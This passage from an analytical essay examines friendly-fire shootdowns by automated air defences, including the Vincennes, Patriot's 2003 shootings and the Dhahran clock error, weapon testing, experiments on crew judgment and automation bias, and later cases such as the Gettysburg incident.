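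The Navy's testers admitted that it took no "mental magician" to guess the direction, but argued that this was irrelevant because Aegis could run fully automatically. Their answer may explain a good deal about the *Vincennes*, because the crew identified the airliner on 3 July 1988 and the worst mistakes were human. Testers who thought the crew hardly mattered had little reason to find out how a crew would handle an ambiguous aircraft during a gunfight.

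In April 1984 the *Ticonderoga* tracked two low-flying targets with the help of ducting, the effect that probably brought the stray military code to the *Vincennes* four years later. The Navy's report on that trial gave the ranges at which the radar had picked up the targets but did not mention the ducting, which the testers had encountered only in a form that made the equipment look better.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) told Congress that results at the Moorestown land site had an "excellent correlation" with results at sea. GAO compared the land and sea results for the cruisers' radar and found that the simulated engagements on land had not predicted how often the ship would hit its targets. In July 1988, Peter Zimmerman cited Aegis as a weapon that had failed in action despite exhaustive laboratory testing. GAO's finding weakens that example. The laboratory tests were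 not exhaustive, and the Pentagon's former test chief had objected to them five years earlier.

GAO compared each test with the conditions that the service had written down for the weapon, so it could miss conditions that the service had overlooked. In five of the six cases it found significant problems with the physical surroundings of the tests, for example because nobody had tried a weapon meant for Europe in European weather. The exception was Aegis, which the Navy had designed for the open ocean. None of GAO's published criticisms of the Aegis trials concerns airliners, civilian transponder codes or displays. CPSR had warned in 1984 that simulations share their designers' blind spots, and here even the outside auditors started from the Navy's idea of what the ship would face.

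The warning about testing therefore fits Aegis fairly well, since the trials differed from war in ways that favoured the weapon and did not include the situation that mattered. The claim that realistic tests were impossible fits less well, because GAO noted that the Navy already had equipment for controlling drones far out at sea, where the crew could not have guessed the direction of attack from the shape of a range. Money may also have influenced the trials. *Machine Failing* quotes *Newsweek*'s claim that the Navy could not risk failing them because Congress might have stopped paying for Aegis.

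### What the Army knew about Patriot

The Army had more specific warnings about Patriot than the Navy had about Aegis. The Defense Science Board called the poor performance of Mode 4, the encrypted signal used to identify friendly aircraft, "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had revealed the problem. Yet in 2003 Patriot still treated a missing Mode 4 reply as one sign of an enemy missile.

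The Tornado's crew were killed after Patriot misclassified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational tests had revealed this risk, but that nobody had corrected it or included it in operators' training. Hawley says much the same about misclassified tracks in general. Scharre wrote the preface to one of Hawley's reports, so the two accounts may not be independent.

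Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of Patriot test reports and assessments by the Army's human-factors specialists, whose job was to check whether soldiers could use the equipment, and found that problems like those of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. The usual response was to call them training issues that units could fix later, but most were never fixed. The Army also assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known trouble classifying tracks, but Hawley writes that no test had checked this. Test planners classed soldiers' performance under "supportability", alongside matters such as maintenance, and tended to measure it with questionnaires.

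None of the Patriot assessments mentioned the *Vincennes*. Hawley thought this remarkable because specialists had discussed the shootdown widely and Patriot worked in a similar way. He was criticising his own profession, which makes the criticism more credible. However, he read the old test reports after the shootings, when he knew which faults had mattered, an advantage GAO's auditors did not have in March 1988.

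Hawley's tests had also shown that an early Patriot control panel was prone to errors. "An insect could land on it even and change the settings," he told Jeffrey Ding for *Machine Failing*. The Army had already paid for the panel and issued it to soldiers anyway.

These cases are awkward for the warning about testing, because Patriot's tests and exercises revealed at least two of those faults, unreliable IFF and misclassified aircraft, before they killed anyone. The failure was in not acting on the tests, which doesn't support the idea that testing is impossible.

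### Hawley's 1992 paper

According to Hawley, Patriot also had close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, when it misclassified or misidentified friendly aircraft while in automatic mode. He calls the reports anecdotal. Better evidence may never have existed, because Patriot had no built-in data recorder at the time and American commanders would not connect portable ones for fear that they would shut the system down.

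The Army announced that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it fired at in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, and later reduced the claim to 24 warheads destroyed. A congressional study found good evidence for no more than four. The Army learned little from combat, supposedly the most realistic test, while it was misreading the results.

In 1992 Hawley was working at Fort Bliss on automation in command posts. He read the research on how people supervise automatic systems and concluded that the Army would have trouble with Patriot's automatic mode. He says he argued this with the people developing the system and its training but "got nowhere", so he made the case in an unpublished paper. After the 2003 shootings he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's investigation. A few days later one of the investigation's technical specialists, who had a copy, asked whether he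 had really written it in 1992 and told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

Hawley is the only source for this story. He told it in 2017 and does not name the investigator. The paper eventually appeared as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). By then it had two more authors, the shootings were two years old, and Hawley had already briefed the Army on their causes, so the published text cannot prove what the draft said. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) gives his account some support, since he wrote it for the Army on the same subject nine years before the shootings.

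Even if the draft was as good as Hawley remembers, it can't have predicted that a Tornado's transponder would lose power or that neighbouring radars would create false missiles. He could have learned from the automation research available in 1992 that crews would trust the computer too much and struggle to step in at short notice. Hawley says his field in general is very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when and how often they will make them. Predictions about kinds of errors support the warning about the human check more than the one about unforeseen conditions.

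### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot battery that should have stopped the Scud at Dhahran on 25 February 1991 never fired. In GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the auditors traced the failure to arithmetic:

1. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers from the moment the crew switched the system on.
2. To predict a missile's next position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. In binary, one tenth is a fraction that never ends, as one third is in decimals. The computer kept only 24 bits and dropped the rest, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth counted.
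3. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.
4. After first detecting a missile, the radar looked for it again only inside a "range gate", a small region around the predicted position. The timing error moved the gate away from the missile.

The error grew steadily with time, as GAO's figures show.

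| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The distances in the table assume a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres, still far too much for Patriot to track the target.

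Nobody has shown that a computer made an arithmetic error in the shootings of 1988 and 2003. A Patriot computer did make one at Dhahran, and a programmer could have found the fault by reading the code, without knowing anything about Iraq. The fault had done little harm until then because the Army designed Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. After the system has run for eight hours, the error for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour is only about 18 metres. Scuds flew more than twice as fast, and the batteries in Saudi Arabia stayed in place and ran for days.

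The Israelis, who had connected data recorders to their Patriots, found the problem first. On 11 February they sent the Army data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but nobody at the Patriot project office worked this out. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

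The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), drawing on Army documents, reports that the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. GAO says it reached Dhahran on the 26th. Both dates can be right if the software took two days to reach Dhahran after entering the country. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport.

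Dhahran is weak evidence that war is impossible to simulate. Testers could have found this fault just by leaving a Patriot switched on for a few days and checking its tracking, and the Army did run an endurance test afterwards. The case better supports Parnas's point that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Users found the fault and programmers fixed it within five days, but 28 people died before the tape carrying the fix arrived.

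### Rare shootings and common faults

A statistical argument supports the 1980s critics' warning about testing, though they did not spell it out for weapons like Patriot. The Defense Science Board noted that with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 batteries, Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.5 million pairings of a flight with a battery, and in two of them Patriot shot down the aircraft.

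No test programme could measure a rate that low. A common rule of thumb is that a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. By that rule, the Army would have needed nearly four million encounters without a mistake to rule out a rate of two in 2.5 million, but it had run only four operational tests of its newest missile.

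Each shootdown required several failures at once, and some of them were common. Transponders repeatedly failed to answer during exercises, and the computer repeatedly misclassified tracks in tests. Testers could learn something useful from seeing either failure a few times, even if no missile ever hit a friendly aircraft on the range.

The false missiles that led to the F/A-18 shooting would have been the hardest problem to catch in testing. The Army had only one flight simulator for Patriot's initial operational test, so it could test only one battery at a time and would have missed any fault that arises between batteries. A second simulator or a large exercise might have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to think of putting that many radars close together. Smith and CPSR had this kind of failure to anticipate in mind.

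When the Army tested corrected Patriot software in 2006, everyone knew what to look for, and the test showed that the old mistakes were still happening. According to Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, the request to release the software to units nevertheless contained the usual assurances that "all is well with the system".

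## Experiments on stress, expectation and trust in machines

Before the shootings, the Navy and the Army knew much more about how their equipment behaved than about how crews judged what it showed them. After 1988 the Navy paid psychologists to study its officers in a simulator. Other researchers, many of them interested in aircraft cockpits, were learning why people follow a computer when it is wrong. The experiments concern three separate mistakes: accepting a machine's wrong advice, misreading its correct data, and seeing what one expects to see. Writers on the shootings often fail to distinguish these findings.

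### Five psychologists before Congress

On 6 October 1988 five psychologists testified to a House Armed Services Committee panel on behalf of the American Psychological Association. Roberts lists them as Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic. Squires's *Peril for Pilots* (1988) reports that they treated the *Vincennes* shootdown as one symptom of a wider problem with automation.

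Pew, who managed the experimental psychology department at the research firm BBN, warned that crews may "regard the computer's recommendation as more authoritative than is warranted" and do less of the work themselves. The witnesses also described the opposite reaction, in which people overwhelmed by data ignore much of it. Helmreich cited two recent airline crashes as examples. On the cockpit recordings, the crews complained that their systems were faulty, but nobody checked, and the systems were working.

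Pew's warning about over-trust doesn't fit the *Vincennes* well, because Aegis made no recommendation about what the aircraft was. The crashes Helmreich discussed are a closer match, since correct readings were available to anyone who looked. Nisbett's remark that under stress "people may treat other people's judgments as fact" fits best. The air-warfare officer did this when he passed on reports of a descent without checking them.

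Helmreich also described how a live round had failed to fire in one of the ship's guns, and the crew had to keep it from exploding. The captain then turned so sharply to aim his remaining gun that the ship heeled 30 degrees. Men in the combat information centre were dodging loose objects that flew through the air just as they noticed the airliner. Pew cited research showing that people make more errors when they have to leave one job unfinished to start another.

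This evidence shows that the conditions on board the Vincennes make mistakes more likely. It can't show that they caused this one, because nobody can rerun that morning without the gunfight and compare. Helmreich stayed within that limit by saying that a crew with more training under stress "might have stopped and examined the links in the chain," but the association's summary treated stress as an established cause. Roberts thought investigations needed people from several disciplines, partly because psychologists tend to find problems in individuals and sociologists tend to find them in structures.

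Nisbett told the panel that the Navy could anticipate such errors and reduce them through training and procedures. Researchers could test this claim, unlike a diagnosis of the crew's state of mind on 3 July.

### Klein and the experienced eye

The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began as psychologists were changing their minds about how experts decide. Older theories had people list their options, score each one and choose the best. The psychologist Gary Klein had interviewed fire commanders about difficult recent fires and found that they rarely did this. In his "recognition-primed" model, an experienced person goes through these steps:

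1. He recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. This tells him what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do.
2. If he has doubts about the usual response, he imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he adapts the response or tries the next most typical one.
3. If events don't go as he expected, he looks again at what kind of situation he is in.

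Klein and his colleagues tested one prediction of this model on chess players and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance. Decisions on Aegis cruisers seem to follow a similar pattern. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) summarises a 1993 study of 183 decisions from 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 were judgments about what was going on, and officers made about 87% of them by matching what they saw to something familiar. For the other 13%, they built a story to explain evidence that didn't fit together. The remaining 80 were about what to do, and officers compared several options in only 5% of them.

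These percentages measure how often officers relied on recognition, but not how often they were right. Chess players learn patterns over thousands of games and find out every time whether a move worked, whereas few naval officers had faced a real air attack. Klein's fire study also relied on interviews, and the *Vincennes* tapes show how much people's memories of an emergency can differ from what happened.

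Klein's model still describes the crew's mistake better than a general appeal to stress. An intelligence warning, a gunfight and the announcement of an F-14 together resembled an attack. Under the model, the aircraft's steady climb should then have surprised someone and made him reconsider what kind of aircraft it was. But several of the men who mattered most were not surprised, because they either did not see the climb or did not believe it.

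Altitude alone would not have helped the Vincennes crew much. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally dismiss an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly between the two. Flight 655 passed 10,000 feet about 20 miles from the ship and was at 13,500 when the first missile hit it, so for about its last two minutes it was in the range where altitude was least useful for judging the threat. Whether it was climbing or descending was a much better clue, but the consoles did not show that directly.

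### Officers in the simulator

In San Diego, the TADMUS researchers built a small mock-up of a cruiser's combat information centre to find out how experienced officers performed with existing equipment. Six pairs, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that mattered and many more in the background. Some approached the ship without answering warnings, and their intentions were unclear.

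The pairs took only about half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Analysts counted an average of 14 serious errors, ranging from nine to 22. They defined a serious error as one that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. Three naval experts who ranked the error counts agreed closely. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to give a required warning or to defend the ship against an aircraft that had come close enough to fire.

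No pair shot down an airliner. The analysts counted two engagements as wrongful because the officers had not identified or warned the aircraft first. Both were against Mirage fighters, which may have been legitimate targets. The lack of airliner shootdowns is weak evidence that such officers would not repeat the *Vincennes* mistake, because six pairs and four scenarios make only 24 runs. Even if the runs were independent, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb they would rule out only a rate above about one in eight.

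Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers mixed up track numbers, such as recalling 7003 as 7033. They also confused climbing aircraft with descending ones and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first judgment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later, or judged an aircraft by old, unrelated intelligence. These errors resemble both main explanations of the reported descent, the captain's theory about a wrong track number and the Navy's finding of scenario fulfilment.

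The officers in this experiment confused climbs with descents even though they were in no mortal danger. Hutchins and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to the limits of attention and short-term memory. This was the most useful early finding of a programme that had been named and funded because of a theory about stress. The experiment can't show how much stress added to the errors, because the researchers made all the scenarios demanding and had no quiet one for comparison.

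### A display that showed the climb

On the existing consoles, an officer could spot a dive only by remembering the aircraft's earlier altitude, and Hutchins and colleagues note that he might be checking three or four aircraft in the same minute. The TADMUS prototype had a panel that plotted each aircraft's altitude and range over time, along with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the aircraft, and the assumptions needed to accept it. This gave a crew that expected an attack a reason to look at evidence that did not fit that expectation. A later version added an arrow beside the altitude to show whether it was rising or falling, much like the change Admiral Crowe had suggested in 1988.

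Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight experienced teams. Each team did two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either. That made 32 runs. The results were as follows:

- With the prototype, teams picked out significantly more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference.
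- They were significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat.
- They exchanged less basic information by voice and had less need to clarify speed, altitude or identity.
- They gave about as many warnings, and pointed guidance radars at about as many aircraft, as before.

The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at nearly six out of seven, and observers found them looking at it in about two-thirds of the moments sampled.

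The experiment is fairly good evidence that a better display helps officers follow a crowded situation, but much weaker evidence that the display would have saved Flight 655. The clearest gain was in defending the ship, which would have helped the *Stark*. The *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake by firing on a harmless aircraft, and the experiment did not measure how often teams did that. The claim that the prototype would reduce such shootings rests on the officers' opinion of the panel that listed evidence for and against.

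The researchers had also predicted that better-informed teams would delay provocative steps such as warnings and radar illumination. When the number of these steps did not change, they suggested that it might not be a good measure of performance in such scenarios. That may be true, but the explanation is less convincing because they offered it after seeing the results. They also could not separate the effects of the individual panels, so it is unknown how much the altitude history contributed.

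Another branch of the programme, in Orlando, worked on training. Its methods included exposing trainees to stress so that it would trouble them less in action, and teaching teams to share information. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, describes a training system that grew out of this work and cites the *Vincennes* and the *Stark* as reasons for it. After seven years, Johnston, Paris and Smith were still planning how to study training and displays together, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. This gap mattered because a crew's habits affect whether anyone looks at a better display.

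### Following a computer that is wrong

The San Diego experiments mainly tested whether officers could make sense of correct data. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when the computer is wrong. Students did a simple simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The aid usually gave correct advice, and the gauges were always accurate.

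When the aid did not report a problem, students using it missed the problem about 40% of the time, while students with only the gauges missed hardly any. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Psychologists call these mistakes errors of omission and errors of commission, respectively. The students could have avoided both by checking the gauges.

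Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to military command. She studied interfaces for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, among other systems, and argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer gives an answer, especially when time is short. She therefore opposed high levels of automation for urgent decisions in changing conditions, where no computer aid can be perfectly reliable.

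By her reasoning, the TADMUS prototype also carried a risk, because it ranked aircraft by priority and displayed its assessment of the threat from each. The designers wanted to leave decisions to people, and officers asked for the power to override the rankings. But an officer who relied on the list might overlook an aircraft near the bottom, much as the students overlooked problems that their aid had not flagged. Morrison and colleagues did not measure what teams did when the prototype's assessment was wrong.

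Later experiments used tasks closer to the decision to shoot. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Patriot crews had received training that, roughly, taught them to operate the system but not where it fails. If soldiers follow the same pattern as the people in the study, such training could leave them with the level of knowledge at which they are most likely to rely on a system too much.

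Colin Holbrook and colleagues published a harsher test in the same year. Their participants briefly saw aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of the targets. A robot also gave an answer, which the researchers had generated at random. When its answer differed from theirs, participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%. They were students and online volunteers, but the researchers had shown them pictures of what such strikes do to civilians and asked them to take the decision seriously.

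### Which mistake happened where

The Aegis data on Flight 655 were correct, so the Vincennes crew was not accepting wrong advice from a machine. The nearest thing to bad advice was the "F-14" label on the large screens, which a person had typed. Officers who believed the label were trusting a colleague's judgment that looked like the computer's.

The *Vincennes* record fits misreading and expectation much better than overloaded memory alone, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. If overloaded memory were the only cause, crews should misreport climbs as descents about as often as the reverse. Expectation should bias errors towards whatever looks like an attack, and the late errors on the *Vincennes* did lean that way. But a man who confused range with altitude would also have reported a descent, whatever he expected. Researchers could separate these causes by showing the same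 flight to crews with different intelligence briefings and counting the errors in each direction. Morrison and colleagues list the confusions but do not give their direction.

In both Patriot shootings the computer displayed a missile that did not exist and people accepted it, which is the error of commission that Skitka and her colleagues studied. The comparison is closest for the F/A-18, because the soldiers near Karbala, like the students in the study, had better data available. The crew that fired on the Tornado had almost nothing to check the symbol against.

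Crews also had some reason to trust the symbol. Of the eleven tracks that Patriot engaged in Iraq, nine were real missiles, so a crew that always hesitated would have taken a serious risk. But this figure overstates the system's accuracy because it excludes tracks wrongly identified as missiles that nobody fired at.

Expectation may have contributed to the Patriot shootings as well, because the Army had trained these crews mainly to fight missiles. An experiment could test this by showing similar crews the Tornado's flight path without the missile symbol. If most of them still called it a missile, the cause would be their expectations or the flight path itself. The symbol would be the cause if most called it an aircraft.

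### What the simulator leaves out

None of these experiments gives a rate that can be applied to combat. A student who follows a wrong instruction two times in three loses nothing, while a soldier might check more carefully because lives depend on him, or less carefully because his own is in danger. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. People in an experiment also know that something is about to happen. The officers in San Diego had at least 11 contacts to deal with in 25 minutes, while a Patriot crew might wait through weeks of quiet before a single symbol appears.

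In the first TADMUS experiment, run in the San Diego simulator, senior officers were the subjects, and Navy personnel working for the researchers played the rest of the air-defence team, including the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator. On the *Vincennes* in 1988, the false F-14 report and the loudest reports of a descent had come from those two posts. The experiment therefore tested how senior officers coped with too much information, but not how a junior crewman's mistake arises and spreads until the captain hears it from several people at once.

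## Comparisons with other engagements and between theories of accident

People study the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootings because they went wrong. There is no board of inquiry when a crew shoots down a real missile or leaves an airliner alone. Alpha Battery's decision to hold its fire in April 2003 became public only because unnamed sources told a television reporter about it. Failures alone can show how a weapon fails, but not how often it fails or whether another weapon or crew would have done better.

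In 1988 more than 1,700 commercial flights a week, or about 88,000 a year, passed through one control centre in the Gulf, and an American ship shot down one of them. Nobody knows how many of the others a crew mistook for a fighter, or how often a captain nearly fired, and these missing cases could matter a great deal. The counts for Patriot in 2003 are better, but authors have calculated very different rates from them.

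### One flight in 20,500, or two engagements in eleven

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 individual flights (sorties) in 30 days of war. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft and engaged nine Iraqi missiles, for a total of eleven engagements.

| Count | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 | How likely was a coalition flight to end with a Patriot hit? |
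| 2 of 11 engagements by Patriot | 18% | When Patriot fired, how often was the target a friend? |
| 3 of 12 engagements by or against Patriot | 25% | When someone fired from or at a Patriot battery, how often was it friendly fire? |

A pilot about to take off would want the first figure, while a soldier deciding whether to believe a missile symbol needs something closer to the second. The figures differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of engagements. To keep friendly aircraft down to 1% of its engagements in that war, Patriot would have had to make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights, or about 1/22 of its actual rate. In a war with 900 enemy missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. An automatic mode that makes sense under heavy missile attack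 was therefore a poor choice in Iraq, even if the machine worked equally well in both settings.

Two events are too few to estimate either rate precisely. If the eleven engagements were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 18% would run from about 2% to 52%. The rate per flight probably makes Patriot look safer than it was, because the Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its permission after 2 April. If the coalition flew at a steady pace, it had flown about 19,000 sorties by then, which gives one loss in roughly 10,000. Many of those flights also never came within range of a battery.

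The figure of three in 12 appears in *Machine Failing* and in *Army of None*, a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre includes the F-16 pilot's attack on a Patriot radar in both the mistakes and the total, and reports that Army investigators called the resulting 25% "unacceptable". But in that incident the pilot chose the wrong target and Patriot fired nothing, so the rate at which Patriot itself picked the wrong target is two in 11.

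### The Black Hawks, Flight 17 and Flight 752

Visual identification, which Congressman Denny Smith thought in 1988 was the only certain way to identify an aircraft, failed over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Two American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots' radars had found two slow, low-flying aircraft that did not give a reliable friendly reply to IFF queries. The lead pilot flew past them and reported Iraqi "Hind" helicopters. His wingman flew past and said that he saw two, which the leader took as confirmation, though the wingman later testified that he had not identified them.

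No computer had classified the helicopters as hostile. The crew of an American radar plane, who were supposed to control the area, had been in contact with the helicopters that morning but did not warn the fighters. The helicopters were sending the wrong Mode 1 code for the zone because nobody had told their crews to change it. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Army officer Scott Snook blamed "practical drift", in which each unit had adapted its routines to its own daily work until the routines no longer fitted together.

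The wingman's ambiguous words had much the same effect as the second Patriot battery's report near Karbala in 2003, since both sounded like independent confirmation but were not. The Black Hawk case also weakens the argument that a simpler weapon would have prevented the later shootings, because the pilots could see their targets, which neither Captain Rogers nor any Patriot crew could, and still misidentified them.

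Other armed forces have also shot down airliners with automated air defences. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men over the shootdown and thought it likely that the launcher's crew had meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. A Buk battery normally has a command vehicle and a separate search radar, but this launcher was working alone with its own, narrower radar. Investigators have never established who was in the crew or what they saw, so the case can't be used as evidence that a display misled them.

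More is known about Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, though mostly from Iran, which shot it down. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian Tor missile unit near Tehran hit the airliner shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's official report, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the city. The operator could not reach his command post and fired without permission. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shooting, but complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its explanation.

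If Iran's explanation is right, the operator had false data, little time and nobody to ask, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But crews have to realign a radar every time they move it. Failing to do so is an ordinary error that a checklist should have caught, so the case is poor evidence for the warning about unforeseen conditions.

### The *Gettysburg*

The engagement most like the *Vincennes* shootdown involved another Aegis cruiser of the same class. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Everyone survived. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier's group that night, and the cruiser's crew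 had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship had targeted a third jet without firing at it. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, along with distractions on watch. The War Zone adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could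 land, and that the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

This mistake differed from the one on the *Vincennes*, where the computer had correct data that people misreported. On the *Gettysburg*, as in the Tornado shooting, some of the information that would have identified a friend was missing, and the crew didn't realise it. The lack of an IFF reply is evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly only if the equipment is working, and the people on watch thought it was.

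A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how Aegis handled IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Yet U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) leaves the software out of its summary of the causes, which lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The *Gettysburg* was running the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

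Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the captain. They thought his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the ship. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The case against him is stronger than the one against Captain Rogers, because he fired close to a carrier that was recovering aircraft. But a captain can't allow for an IFF failure that his crew don't know about. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

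### Shootings in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during combat with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* later reported that officials familiar with early findings suspected one Kuwaiti fighter pilot, rather than a missile battery on the ground, of firing three missiles and hitting all three aircraft.

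If that is right, the war's worst known friendly-fire incident is more like the Black Hawk shootdown than the Patriot incidents. No final finding has confirmed it, so the case should not yet count as evidence for or against automated air defence.

On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The journalist Nicholas Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the military is still investigating.

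The table leaves out these two unfinished investigations and compares the older cases.

| Case | Who fired | What was wrong with the information | Contact with others who might have known better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis cruiser | The crew misreported correct data and attached a stray code to the airliner | Good, but the *Sides* did not object |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Two F-15 pilots | IFF gave no reliable friendly reply, and the pilots misjudged what they saw | Good, but the radar plane gave no warning |
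| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot battery | A false missile symbol and no IFF reply | Weak |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot battery | A false missile track | Good, but the others shared the mistake |
| Flight 17, 2014 | Buk launcher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Tor launcher | A misaligned radar, according to Iran | None |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Aegis cruiser | Faulty IFF and an unreliable data link | Unreliable |

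The engagements vary widely in how automated they were, from a pilot identifying a target by eye to Patriot's automatic mode. In every case where the facts are known, someone outside the shooter's immediate team either had better information or could have helped to check, but no correction reached the shooter. That suggests money spent on communications might do as much good as money spent on classification software. But the selection problem applies here too, because crews may also work with bad links on many days when nothing goes wrong, and nobody has counted those days.

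### Aegis and Patriot in practice

Before the *Gettysburg* shooting, writers on automated weapons often held up Aegis as a dangerous machine in careful hands. Scharre wrote that nearly 30 years had passed since the *Vincennes* without a similar incident. He visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where sailors showed him the system's four settings in a simulator:

- **Manual:** The crew carries out each step. A shot took less than a minute.
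- **Semi-Auto:** The computer does part of the work of preparing a shot, which cut the time by more than half. A person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** The computer does more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves.
- **Auto-Special:** The computer fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. This took only a few heartbeats.

Even in the last setting, an officer kept his hand on a key that could cut power to the weapons, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Scharre realised that the sailors did not trust the automation, and that their distrust was deliberate.

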